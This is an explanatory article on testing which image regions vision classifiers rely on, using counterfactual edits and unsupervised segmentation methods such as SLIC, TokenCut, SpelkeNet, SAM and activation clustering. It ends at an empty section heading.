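# Counterfactual image editing and unsupervised segmentation as tests of what a vision model relies on

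## What it means for a vision model to rely on part of an image

A vision model is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that takes an image and returns something about it, such as a label, a caption or an answer to a question. It learns from large numbers of examples, and nobody specifies which parts of an image it should use. Researchers can test whether it relies on a particular part by changing that part and checking whether the output changes. The edited picture is called a counterfactual image. One chosen thing in it is different from the original, and the rest should stay the same. The test also needs a way to divide the image into parts. Many researchers use unsupervised segmentation, which does this without human-drawn outlines or labels.

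A classifier that correctly labels a photograph of a wolf in snow may have relied on the animal or on the snow. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies using 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further images, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour or pose. They then showed ten of its predictions, eight of them correct, to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Ten students trusted the model, and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After the students also saw the image regions that an explanation method had picked out, only three trusted the model and 25 mentioned snow.

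### How the models work

An image is a grid of pixels, each holding three numbers for red, green and blue. A classifier turns the grid into a raw score z_c for each class c. Softmax then converts the scores into probabilities by dividing exp(z_c) by the sum of exp(z_k) over all classes k. Because the probabilities add up to one, the probability of "husky" can fall because the image has lost evidence for a husky or gained evidence for another class.

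A convolutional network computes its scores by sliding small filters over the image. In the network that Zeiler and Fergus (2013) studied in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, 96 filters of 7 by 7 pixels pass over a 224-by-224 image, further layers filter the result, and the final layer scores 1,000 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The second layer responds to corners and colour edges, the third to textures, the fourth to things like dog faces, and the fifth to whole objects. A vision transformer cuts the image into small squares and represents each one by a vector, its patch token. Attention layers then update every token with a weighted mix of information from the others. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) note in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* that part of an image can be removed from a transformer's input by leaving out its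 tokens, whereas a convolutional network needs a picture without holes.

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of an image encoder and a text encoder. Its training pulled the vectors of matching images and captions together and pushed those of mismatched pairs apart. CLIP classifies a photograph by comparing its vector with the vectors of phrases such as "a photo of a husky" and choosing the closest, so it needs no fixed list of classes. Vision-language models (VLMs) take images and text together as input, and most of those in later sections answer questions about an image in words. Diffusion models learn to remove noise from images, and can then generate a new image step by step from pure noise, usually guided by a text prompt. Tests of reliance mostly use them to edit images, for example by inpainting, which fills a removed region with generated content that fits the surroundings.

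### Reliance as a difference

Let f(x) be the output of interest, say the probability of "husky" for image x. Let x′ be the same image with region R changed and everything else left alone. The effect of the change is

f(x) − f(x′).

A model relies on R if changing R, with the rest held fixed, changes the output. A large positive difference means the original content of R supported the answer, and a negative one means it counted against the answer. The deliberate change is called an intervention. Comparing photographs that happen to differ is a weaker procedure, because a husky on a lawn and a husky on snow are usually different dogs in different light. *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity* (2026) treats the input variables as the causes and the model's output as the effect. The resulting claims are about one fixed, trained model, not about what makes an animal a husky.

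Zeiler and Fergus tested this by sliding a grey square over an image and recording, at each position, the probability of the correct class and the most probable label. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the top label became "tennis ball". At most other positions the label stayed the same. Their other two pictures show that what a network relies on can't be safely inferred from its internal features. In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature in the fifth layer responded to the lettering on the bodywork, but the class probability was most sensitive to the wheel. In a scene with several objects, the strongest feature responded to faces, but the output depended on the dog.

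These three images are hand-picked. A grey square is also unusual in a photograph, so part of the drop may come from the blanking itself rather than from the lost content. Jain and colleagues call this distortion missingness bias.

### Why accuracy and heatmaps are not enough

A model can be highly accurate without using the right part of the image. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) show this with a toy example in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left and the moons always in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same layout, but no better than random guessing when the shapes moved to other corners. On images with the original layout, rules based on shape, location or the number of white pixels all give correct answers, so accuracy on those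 images can't show which rule the network uses.

Location here is a shortcut, meaning a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task is about. Geirhos and colleagues also describe a pneumonia detector that worked on X-rays from the hospitals it was trained on but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and combined this with how common pneumonia was there. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) explains that nothing in ordinary training stops a model from using only such cues, and that test accuracy can stay high as long as the test data contain them too.

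A model with higher accuracy on held-out data can do worse than another on new data. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a text classifier to separate posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94.0% accuracy on held-out posts. One of its cues was the word "Posting", which occurred in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class. A second version, trained after the researchers had removed many such words, reached only 88.6%. On a new set of web pages, however, the original scored 57.3% and the second version 69.0%. Testing on new data can reveal that something is wrong, but identifying the cue responsible still requires intervening on it.

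Heatmaps, also called saliency maps, colour each pixel by its supposed importance. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether such maps depend on the model. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output end, and recomputed the maps each time. Two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, produced nearly the same maps for the randomised network as for the trained one. Their maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, which involves no trained model. Maps from plain gradients and from GradCAM did change, so these methods passed the test.

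Researchers still use this check. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, applies it to the maps of a new transformer design. But a map that changes with the weights can still highlight the wrong region, and editing that region is a way to find out. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, tested a heatmap that highlighted the back bumper of a truck. When they blurred the bumper, the score for "truck" rose from 0.717 to 0.850.

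Comparing a heatmap with outlines drawn by people does not show whether the heatmap correctly identifies what the model relies on. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) give the example of a car on a road. If the model relies on the road to classify the image, a correct heatmap highlights the road, but comparing the heatmap with a box around the car counts this as an error.

### Necessity and sufficiency

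A region R of an image is necessary if removing it changes the model's answer, and sufficient if keeping only R preserves the answer. A region can be sufficient without being necessary. In a photograph of two huskies, for example, either dog alone may be enough for the label, so removing one at a time barely changes the model's output. A tester who ran only that test would wrongly conclude that the model relies on neither dog. A region can also be necessary without being sufficient, as when a model needs both dog and snow.

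*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) gives both notions a scale. Let f_S(x) be the average output when the pixels in set S keep their values and the rest come from some reference distribution, and let f_∅ be the average output when no pixel keeps its value. Then, for a tolerance ε:

- S is ε-sufficient if f_S(x) is within ε of f(x).
- S is ε-necessary if, with S removed and the rest kept, the output is within ε of f_∅.

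Necessity here is stricter than losing the label, since removing the set has to bring the output down to within ε of f_∅, the output for an image with nothing in it. The paper also proves that a sufficient set A and a necessary set B must overlap if every larger set containing A is also ε-sufficient and f(x) and f_∅ are more than 2ε apart. If A and B did not overlap, removing B would leave all of A in place, and the output would have to be within ε of both f(x) and f_∅, which is impossible.

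The assumption about larger sets fails for real classifiers. In *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, Kelly and Chockler (2025) took a photograph that ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, labels "ladybug", and found a small set of pixels that gives the same label with everything else masked. Adding a few more pixels from the same photograph (the paper gives both 10 and 20) changed the label to "eft", a young newt. A sufficient set can also give the label with much lower confidence than the full image does. For a picture of a washbasin, the smallest sufficient set had a confidence of 0.04, against 0.6 for the full image.

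Fong and Vedaldi turned both tests into search problems, so that the researcher no longer has to guess the region. Their method learns a mask m with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, where 1 leaves the pixel alone and 0 replaces it, usually by a strong blur. In what they call the deletion game, the computer looks for the mask that minimises

λ‖1 − m‖₁ + f_c(Φ(x; m)).

Here Φ(x; m) is the masked image and f_c is the score of class c. The first term penalises the amount of image deleted, with weight λ, and the second penalises a high score, so the result is a small region whose deletion makes the score low. The preservation game instead minimises λ‖m‖₁ − f_c(Φ(x; m)) to find a small region that is enough to keep the score high.

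Without constraints, the search drew sharp, unnatural patterns in the sky of one image when it should have deleted a pole, because such patterns also disrupt the network's output. Fong and Vedaldi therefore made the masks coarse (28 by 28 cells) and smooth, and shifted them at random by a few pixels during the search. One of the resulting masks, for an image of class "chocolate sauce", covered a spoon but not the jar of sauce. Blurring each by hand confirmed that the spoon mattered more. They suggest this is because ImageNet's chocolate-sauce pictures contain more spoons than jars, which seemed to be true of the pictures they looked at.

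### Two meanings of "counterfactual"

Researchers use "counterfactual" to mean two things. One is the smallest edit that flips a decision. Kelly and Chockler describe the logical version, called a contrastive explanation, which is a minimal set of features that can be changed, with all others fixed, to alter the prediction. For images, the usual form is the visual counterfactual explanation, where researchers search for a small, realistic edit that makes a classifier give a different answer of their choice.

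The other use is about how the scene would have looked if one thing had been different. Shukla (2025), in *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals*, illustrates it with a well-known hiring study. Science faculty received the same résumé for a lab manager post, under the name John or Jennifer, and favoured John.

To find the smallest edit that changes a model's answer, the researcher chooses the new answer ("wolf") and searches for an edit that produces it, such as longer legs or more snow. The search will nearly always find some edit, even for a model with no shortcuts, so the evidence is in what the edit changed. To test a different scene, the researcher instead chooses the edit (the same dog on grass) and observes the answer. The answer may stay the same, which is also informative.

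The second use also makes "the rest held fixed" harder to define. If a dog photographed on snow were on grass instead, it would have no snow on its paws and less white light on its belly. Changing only the background pixels leaves those traces in the image, but repainting them changes the dog, which was supposed to stay fixed.

### Region, replacement and readout

In all of these tests, the researcher has to choose a region of the image, which might be a square, a set of similar adjacent pixels, or a whole object. The researcher also chooses what to replace it with, such as grey, blur or generated grass, and which output to measure: a probability, a change of label, CLIP's similarity to a phrase, or the words of a VLM's answer. Each choice can alter the result. Petsiuk and colleagues point out that an oval piece of a photograph, pasted onto a plain canvas, may be classified as "balloon" because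 of its outline alone.

Deletion and insertion curves evaluate a whole ranking of regions. For a deletion curve, one removes the regions ranked most important first and plots the class probability against the fraction of the image removed. If the ranking is good, the curve falls steeply and the area under it is small. For an insertion curve, one starts from an empty or blurred image and adds the regions in the same order, so a good ranking gives a large area. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) proposed a forerunner that removes regions most relevant first, then repeats the process least relevant first, and measures the area between the two curves. This cancels some of the effect that replacing regions has regardless of their order.

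Petsiuk and colleagues use a constant colour for deletion, because a good classifier can fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings. They use a blurred canvas for insertion, because it avoids the sharp outlines that cause the balloon problem. The two curves sometimes favour different rankings. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) explains that deletion starts at the real image and so tests the model close to it, whereas insertion starts far away, at pure black in that paper. Sharply focused maps tend to score better on deletion and more spread-out ones on insertion, so a single score depends on the starting image as well as the ranking.

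Researchers have increasingly let algorithms choose which region of an image to change and what to replace it with. Zeiler and Fergus fixed the region's shape and its grey filling in advance. Fong and Vedaldi used optimisation to choose the region, but replaced its contents with blur, noise or flat colour. They would have preferred natural-looking changes, but had no access to the process that generates images. Generative models now approximate that process, and researchers use them to fill in a removed region, swap a background, or search for the edit itself. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) combines the older and newer methods by using masking to find minimal sufficient sets of pixels, then generating counterfactual medical images based on them.

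## Dividing an image into regions without human labels

To test whether a model relies on part of an image, a researcher first has to decide what counts as a part. Single pixels are the smallest choice, but a 224-by-224 image has 50,176 of them, and changing one usually has almost no effect on the output. Larger parts also reduce the number of possible tests. If each part is either kept or removed, 50 regions give about 10^15 possible images, which is far too many to try. For 50,176 pixels, the number of possible images has more than 15,000 digits. Researchers therefore group pixels into segments and change each segment as a unit.

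People can draw the segments by hand, but they tend to outline what they expect the model to use. In a photograph of a husky, an annotator would outline the dog and perhaps the snow. In the X-rays that Geirhos and colleagues describe, an annotator would probably outline the lungs but not the metal token that revealed the hospital, so a test using those outlines would miss the shortcut. Existing collections of masks have the same limitation. COCO, a large set of everyday photographs, has object masks for only 80 categories.

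Unsupervised segmentation can pick out regions that nobody thought of, but it still has to assume what belongs together, such as pixels of similar colour, patches with similar features, or things that would move together. Most tests need a partition, in which every pixel belongs to exactly one segment. Ideally, no segment covers two different things. If a segment contains both a paw and the snow beside it, removing that segment removes both, and the researcher can't tell which one changed the output.

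### Superpixels

The simplest methods use only colour and position, and produce superpixels, which are small segments of adjacent, similar pixels. The best known is SLIC, short for simple linear iterative clustering. Walther, Giraud and Clément (2025), in *Superpixel Anything*, describe it as a local version of k-means, a standard algorithm that sorts points into k groups. K-means assigns each point to the nearest group centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats. For an image, SLIC works as follows:

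1. The user chooses the number of superpixels, K. If the image has N pixels, SLIC places K centres on a regular grid with spacing S = √(N/K), and shifts each one slightly if it lies on an edge.
2. SLIC describes each pixel by five numbers: three for its colour and two for its position. The colours are in the Lab colour space, where equal distances look roughly equally different to people.
3. Each pixel joins the centre with the smallest distance D = √(d_c² + m²(d_s/S)²). Here d_c is the difference in colour, d_s is the distance in pixels, and m is a weight that the user sets. SLIC saves time by comparing each centre only with the pixels in a square of side 2S around it.
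4. Each centre moves to the average colour and position of its pixels. SLIC then repeats steps 3 and 4, usually about ten times.
5. SLIC merges stray fragments into neighbouring superpixels, so that each superpixel is a single connected piece.

The weight m controls how closely the superpixels follow colour. Take a 200-by-200 image with 100 superpixels, so S = 20. Suppose a pixel lies 5 pixels from centre A, with a colour difference of 20, and 15 pixels from centre B, with a colour difference of 5. If m = 10, its distances to A and B are 20.2 and 9.0, so it joins B, which has the more similar colour. If m = 40, the distances are 22.4 and 30.4, so it joins A, which is nearer. A high m gives compact superpixels, but these can cut across the edges of objects.

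Felzenszwalb and Huttenlocher's 2004 graph method instead starts with every pixel as its own segment and merges segments. It links neighbouring pixels and goes through the links from the smallest colour difference to the largest. Two segments merge if the difference across the link is small compared with the differences inside both of them. The method adds an allowance that shrinks as a segment grows, so small segments merge easily. A textured lawn can become one segment because its internal differences are large.

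Quickshift uses the same five numbers per pixel as SLIC. It estimates how many similar pixels lie around each pixel, then links each pixel to its nearest neighbour in a denser area. Finally, it removes links longer than a set length, which leaves separate trees of pixels that become the segments.

Felzenszwalb's method and Quickshift don't let the user set the number of segments directly. Their segments can also vary widely in size within an image, while SLIC's are closer in size. Uneven sizes make it harder to compare the effects of removing different segments, since removing a large one may have a larger effect simply because more of the image is gone.

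All three methods have trouble where an object and its background are similar in colour, as with a white husky on snow. Newer superpixel methods therefore add features from a neural network. But as Walther and colleagues explain, those networks usually learn from human segmentations, often those of the 200 training images in the Berkeley Segmentation Dataset, so these methods are no longer unsupervised.

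### Cutting a graph of patches

Vision transformers can provide better features without human masks. DINO, which Meta researchers released in 2021, learned from unlabelled images by comparing the features of a whole image with those of random crops from it. In the trained network, patches of the same object tend to have similar feature vectors. According to *Enhancing Object Discovery for Unsupervised Instance Segmentation and Object Detection* (Feng, Gao and Li, 2025), TokenCut (2022) was the first method to divide images by applying the normalised cut to DINO's features.

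The normalised cut, which Shi and Malik introduced in 2000, treats the image as a graph. Every patch is a node, and the link between two patches has a weight that expresses their similarity. The aim is to split the set of all patches V into two groups, A and B, at the lowest cost. Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo (2026), in *PANC*, give the cost as

Ncut(A, B) = cut(A, B)/assoc(A, V) + cut(A, B)/assoc(B, V).

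Here cut(A, B) is the total weight of the links between the two groups, and assoc(A, V) is the total weight of the links from patches in A to all patches, including those in A.

Suppose there are only four patches, two of dog and two of snow. The weight is 1 within each pair and 0.1 between a dog patch and a snow patch, and no patch has a link to itself, so each patch's links total 1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.2. Splitting the dog from the snow cuts four links of 0.1, so the cut is 0.4. Since assoc is 2.4 for each group, the normalized cut is 0.4/2.4 + 0.4/2.4 = 0.33. Splitting off a single patch cuts links of total weight 1.2, which gives a much worse normalized cut of 1.2/1.2 + 1.2/3.6 = 1.33.

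The denominators matter more in larger graphs. With 50 dog patches and 50 snow patches and the same weights, separating dog from snow cuts 2,500 links with a total weight of 250. Splitting off one patch cuts a total weight of only 54, so an algorithm that minimised the cut alone would remove a single patch. The normalised cost is 0.19 for separating dog from snow and 1.01 for splitting off one patch, so minimising it still separates the dog from the snow.

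Checking every possible split would take too long, so in practice the methods solve an easier problem in which each patch receives a number instead of a group. They put the weights in a matrix W and each patch's total weight on the diagonal of a matrix D, and solve

(D − W)y = λDy.

The smallest solution, λ = 0, gives every patch the same number, so it can't divide the image. The methods therefore use the vector y for the second smallest λ. In the four-patch case this is (1, 1, −1, −1), with λ = 0.33, and splitting it at its average of zero separates the dog from the snow. On real photographs the numbers are less clearly separated, and splitting at the average may not minimize the objective.

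Feng and colleagues describe how TokenCut and its successors apply this. These methods take the "key" vectors from DINO's last attention layer, which the layer uses to compare patches, and compute the cosine similarity of each pair. In Feng and colleagues' own version, the weight is 1 if the similarity, after some rescaling, is at least 0.15, and 0.00001 otherwise. After the split, the method must decide which side is the object. TokenCut chooses the side with the most extreme value in y. A later rule requires the object to cover fewer than three of the image's four corners. This rule suits photographs with a subject in the middle, and it assumes that people take pictures that way.

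TokenCut finds one object per image. CutLER (2023) looks for more by cutting the remaining background again, up to three cuts in total, and then trains a detector on the resulting masks. Feng and colleagues cut only once. They sharpen the boundaries in y by subtracting from each patch its average difference from its neighbours, then treat each connected piece of foreground as a separate object. This takes 0.24 seconds per image, compared with 5.6 seconds for CutLER's repeated cuts. Their detector's average precision on COCO is 20.1 out of 100, counting a mask as correct if it overlaps a human one by at least 50%. CutLER's is 18.9, and both scores are low. Before detector training, each method finds fewer than two masks per COCO image on average, whereas annotators marked about seven objects. Much of the picture therefore stays in one large background segment.

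In *Falcon*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) point out that repeated two-way cuts also can't undo a bad early split, even if a different set of cuts would have been better overall. Their method divides the patches into K groups at once by minimising the sum of cut(P_k, rest)/assoc(P_k, V) over all groups P_k. It starts from a random soft assignment, in which each patch belongs partly to every group, and adjusts the assignment and the link weights in turn. It then uses colour and depth to refine the edges, because the cut can't draw a boundary finer than a patch. Every patch, including those in the background, is assigned to a group, so the result is a partition. Zhang and colleagues report an average improvement of 2.5% over earlier unsupervised methods on six benchmarks, with about 30% less running time than other graph-based methods.

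Newer features improve the results on ordinary photographs, but not on every kind of image. Gutiérrez and colleagues ran TokenCut with DINOv3, a 2025 successor to DINO, and measured intersection over union (IoU), the area that two masks share divided by the area they cover together. On DUTS, a test set of photographs with a prominent object, the average IoU with human masks rose from 57.6% to 62.1%. A version of DINOv3 trained on satellite images raised the average from 30.1% to 46.2% on pictures of cracks in road surfaces, but lowered it from 67.5% to 55.4% on close-ups of skin lesions. Anyone testing a medical classifier with such segments would therefore need to check them first.

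In a scene with several objects, the cut may also pick the wrong one. Gutiérrez and colleagues tested this on eight COCO images containing both people and dogs. Without guidance, the average IoU was 35.6% when the target was people and 48.8% when it was dogs. Their method, PANC, adds patches from other, annotated images to the graph and connects them to two extra nodes, one for the target and one for the background. This raised the figures to 60.6% and 56.8%. However, PANC is not unsupervised, because someone has to annotate those images and choose the target.

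### Pushing one point and seeing what moves

Another way to find segments is to predict which pixels would move together. Bear, Feigelis and colleagues (2023) do this with a video-prediction model in *Unifying (Machine) Vision via Counterfactual World Modeling*. Their approach, Counterfactual World Modeling (CWM), intervenes on an image to find regions, which a researcher may later use to test a separate model, such as a classifier.

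In training, the video model receives one complete frame of a video and about 1% of the patches in a frame shortly afterwards, and has to fill in the rest of the second frame. To do this well, it has to work out from a few patches how each object has moved. No human masks or labels are involved. To find a segment in a still image, CWM then takes these steps:

1. Copy one patch of the image, for example from a cup, to a slightly different position in an otherwise empty second frame.
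2. Let the model fill in the rest of that frame. If it has learned that cups move as a whole, it draws the entire cup in the new position.
3. Compute how far each pixel has moved between the original image and the prediction. The pixels that moved form the segment.

The developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke found that young babies group things that move together. Building on her finding, Bear and colleagues define a "Spelke object" as a collection of physical stuff that moves together in everyday interactions.

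A single moved patch can be ambiguous, because the model may treat it as camera motion and shift the whole scene. To deal with this, Bear and colleagues use a version of the model that also receives head-motion data, and set the head motion to zero. If one object rests on another, both may move, so they add a second patch that stays in its original place to mark that part as stationary. They also average over many patch movements, because low-contrast patches and physically impossible movements give poor segments.

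Venkatesh, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Physical Dynamics with Counterfactual World Modeling*, trained a detector on CWM's segments and compared it with CutLER on COCO. CWM had an average precision of 8.2 and CutLER 8.4, so they matched the human masks about equally well. FreeSOLO, an earlier unsupervised method, scored 4.3.

CWM makes a single prediction per push. But if someone pushes a person's hand, the hand might move alone or the whole person might move, and CWM's prediction is a blurred average of the two. SpelkeNet, which Venkatesh, Kotar and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering and using Spelke segments*, introduced, instead predicts a probability distribution over movements. It is a transformer with 7 billion parameters, trained mainly on video. It first estimates how likely each part of the image is to move while the camera stays still, which excludes most walls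 and sky. It then applies virtual pushes in several directions at one of the movable points. If f_r is the r-th of R pushes and E_r(u) is the predicted movement of pixel u, the pixel's score is

score(u) = (1/R) Σ_r ⟨f_r, E_r(u)⟩.

The term in angle brackets is large if the pixel moves in the direction of the push. Suppose the pushes are one unit to the right and one unit to the left. Another pixel on the same cup follows both, so it gets 1 each time and averages 1. A pixel on a passing car, which the model predicts will drive right in either case, gets 1 and −1 and averages 0. The segment is made up of the pixels that score above a threshold set automatically for each image.

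To test SpelkeNet, Venkatesh and colleagues built SpelkeBench, a set of 500 images with masks of objects that can move independently. They started from existing masks and removed background regions, such as sky, and immovable objects, such as kitchen sinks. They drew masks for 50 robot images that had none. In one test, each method received a point on an object and had to return the object's mask. In the other, it had to find all the objects without being given any points. Recall is the share of true objects that a method found, and precision is the share of its segments that matched a true object, both averaged over several levels of required overlap.

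| Method | Learned from masks | Recall, point given | IoU, point given | Precision, automatic | Recall, automatic | IoU, automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpelkeNet | no | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| SAM 2 | yes | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.11 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| CWM | no | 0.33 | 0.48 | – | – | – |
| DINO (best version) | no | 0.27 | 0.50 | – | – | – |
| CutLER | no | – | – | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
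| ProMerge | no | – | – | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.43 |

When given a point, SpelkeNet outperformed the other methods, including SAM 2, a segmentation model from Meta trained on masks. Without a point, it found fewer of the objects than SAM 2, and its segments were correct less often than those of CutLER or ProMerge, another unsupervised method. The CutLER and ProMerge figures are for the masks they extract before any detector training. SpelkeBench also uses SpelkeNet's definition of an object, which the other methods were not built for. SAM 2's precision is low largely because it splits objects into parts, and SpelkeBench counts a part, such as a logo on a bottle, as an error.

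A separate segment for a logo can be useful in a test of reliance, because the logo may be what the model uses. SpelkeNet would put the logo in the same segment as the bottle. SpelkeNet also leaves out snow, grass and walls, where many shortcuts are found, so a researcher would have to treat the background as an extra region and perhaps divide it with SLIC. When Venkatesh and colleagues pushed the bottom object in a stack, the segment included everything on top of it.

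SpelkeNet's segments are more useful than SAM's when the test involves moving an object realistically. Venkatesh and colleagues used four image editors to move or rotate objects in 100 photographs, and compared the results with photographs of the real change. All four editors placed the objects more accurately with SpelkeNet's segments than with SAM's. For one editor, the overlap with the object's true position rose from 0.63 to 0.78.

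DINO's features have a different weakness. They tend to merge several objects of the same kind. Merging them can help in cases like the photograph of two huskies, where the label changes only if both dogs are removed together.

### Segment Anything

The Segment Anything Model (SAM), which Meta released in 2023, takes an image and a prompt, such as a point or a box, and returns a mask. SAM 2 extends this to video. SAM 3, from 2025, also accepts a short phrase such as "teddy bear" and returns masks for whatever matches it. None of these models is unsupervised, because they learned from masks. Zhang and colleagues put SAM's training data at 1.1 billion segmentation annotations. Researchers can still use the models without labelling new images, which is what matters in practice for many tests. But the masks reflect what the people and procedures behind the training data counted as an object.

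To obtain segments for a whole image, one can prompt SAM with a grid of points. The resulting masks are not yet a partition, since some overlap and some pixels have no mask at all. Walther and colleagues turn them into one as follows:

1. Prompt SAM with a grid of 32 by 32 points and discard very small masks.
2. Where two masks overlap, remove the smaller one from the larger one, until no overlaps remain.
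3. Group the pixels without a mask into connected areas, and treat each large area as a background region.
4. Leave the remaining thin strips, which mostly lie along the edges of objects, unassigned for now.
5. Divide each region into superpixels, in proportion to its area. With 50 superpixels in total, a dog that fills 30% of the image gets 15. Pixels in the strips can join any nearby superpixel, but all others have to stay within their own region.

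The second step can split an object into several regions, which affects removal tests. If SAM returns one mask for a dog and another for its collar, the collar becomes a separate region and leaves a hole in the dog region. Removing only the dog region then leaves the collar in the picture, which may be enough for the model to recognise a dog. To remove both, the researcher has to combine the two regions.

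Walther and colleagues' superpixels follow human-drawn object outlines more accurately than superpixels from the other methods they tested, and are still fairly regular in shape. The network that computes the pixel features was also trained on human segmentations, so the procedure relies on human labels at two points.

### When the segmenter misreads the image

SAM 3's text prompts let a researcher simply type "husky" and receive a region. This again limits the test to things the researcher thought of, and the mask may also cover something that isn't a husky. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Concepts*, examined this second problem with a benchmark called CAFE. It has 2,146 edited images, each with a mask of the edited object, a correct phrase and a misleading one. There are three types of edit:

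- **Surface:** a suitcase has a giraffe pattern, and the misleading phrase is "giraffe".
- **Context:** a teddy bear sits in a snowy landscape, and the misleading phrase is "polar bear".
- **Material:** an aeroplane consists of cloud, and the misleading phrase is "real airplane". The correct phrase is "cloud".

One AI model wrote the editing instructions and another carried them out. Human reviewers then kept only 4.4% of the 48,423 results, which shows how often such edits fail.

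SAM 3 accepted the misleading phrase for 10.3% of the surface edits, 7.9% of the context edits and 66.3% of the material edits. It did so for 21.2% of all images, and in nearly all of these cases (20.5% of all images) its mask was on the edited object. For 37.8% of the material edits, it accepted the misleading phrase and failed to return the right mask for the correct phrase. Grounded SAM 2, which combines SAM 2 with a separate model that finds objects from text, accepted 94.5% of all misleading phrases.

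The 66.3% for material edits may partly reflect how SAM 3 handles adjectives. CAFE's misleading phrase for a crystal sculpture of a dove is "living dove". People often call such a sculpture a dove, so a model that recognises the shape and gives little weight to "living" would accept the phrase. The result still suggests that SAM 3 relies much more on shape than on material when it matches these phrases to objects.

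Liang and colleagues also had GPT-5.5, a vision-language model, check SAM 3's masks. This reduced the share of accepted misleading phrases from 66.3% to 29.2% for material edits, but raised it from 7.9% to 12.0% for context edits. Segmenting an edited image is therefore risky, because the edit can mislead the segmenter as well as the model under test. It is safer to draw the regions on the original photograph and reuse them for the edited version, as long as the edit has not moved anything.

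## Using the tested model's own features to draw the regions

SLIC, TokenCut and SAM draw regions without using the model under test, which may divide the image differently. A segment may therefore combine something the model relies on, such as a car's wheels, with something it ignores, such as a person next to the car. Segments can also be too small. If a classifier relies on the sea to recognise a ship and SLIC cuts the sea into 20 pieces, removing one leaves the other 19, so the score may hardly change.

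One remedy is to cluster the features that the tested model itself computes from the image. Pixels that the model represents similarly then end up in the same segment, even if a strong edge separates them.

### Clustering a classifier's activations

Boubekki, Fadel and Mair (2024), in *Leveraging Activations for Superpixel Explanations*, call their version of this Neuro-Activated Superpixels (NAS). It uses a classifier's activations, which are the values that its layers output. In a convolutional network, the activations at each depth form a grid with one vector per cell. NAS works as follows:

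1. Run the image through the classifier and keep the activations from several depths.
2. Enlarge each grid to the size of the image, so that every pixel has one vector per depth.
3. Scale each vector to length 1, then divide it by one plus its number of entries. Deeper layers usually have more entries per vector, so this reduces their weight.
4. Join each pixel's vectors end to end, and sort the pixels into K groups with k-means. Each connected piece of a group is a superpixel.

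Boubekki and colleagues tried this on a photograph of a car and a woman from STL-10, a set of small images in ten classes. They used four classifiers, features from the three deepest of five depths, and K = 5. The resulting superpixels followed the woman's outline but also included both wheels. SLIC and Felzenszwalb's method, which follow the edges in the image, isolated parts of her. Felzenszwalb's method also gave the car's door handle its own segment. STL-10 has no class for people, and Boubekki and colleagues conclude that the classifiers don't treat the woman as relevant to the label.

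The clusters alone don't establish this. If the wheels are important for "car", as Boubekki and colleagues assume, a segment that contains both the wheels and the woman could equally mean that the classifier treats the woman as further evidence of a car. Removing only the woman would help settle the question, but removing the NAS segment also removes the wheels.

The segments also depend on the settings. In ResNet18, a small convolutional network, the woman gets her own segment if K is 10, or if K is 5 and NAS uses all five depths. K-means starts from a random state, so two runs with the same settings divided the car photograph differently. Across ten runs, the boundaries varied around a fairly stable average. Hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly merges the most similar groups, gives the same result every time but takes much longer.

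Clustering can still suggest things to test that an annotator would miss. When Boubekki and colleagues clustered the activations from all of STL-10's bird training images together, one of the ten clusters covered heads, tails, eyes and long feathers, but also a watermark. Testing whether the "bird" label depends on the watermark would require removing it.

In another experiment, Boubekki and colleagues removed segments by replacing them with a uniform colour. They searched, one segment at a time, for the order of removal that kept the score for the correct class as high as possible. For one photograph of a bird, the search removed the bird first, but the classifier still recognised it from the outline of the hole. Removing a segment that closely fits an object can therefore leave the object's shape in the image.

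Averaged over 1,000 images, the area under the resulting score curve was 91.1% with NAS segments and 87.8% with SLIC segments. An area of 100% would mean that the score never fell. The results varied widely between images. Boubekki and colleagues also averaged existing heatmaps over the segments and removed the least important segments first. NAS and SLIC performed similarly overall in this test, but SLIC did better (69.3% against 61.3%) with layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a score back through the network to the pixels.

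NAS had a clearer advantage in locating birds. With GradCAM++, a variant of GradCAM, a box around the highlighted area overlapped the human-drawn box by at least 70% in 9.9% of images. NAS raised that share to 31.0%, while SLIC raised it only to 11.0%. But, as with any heatmap, a better fit to the bird doesn't show that the classifier relies on the bird.

### Grouping segments across images

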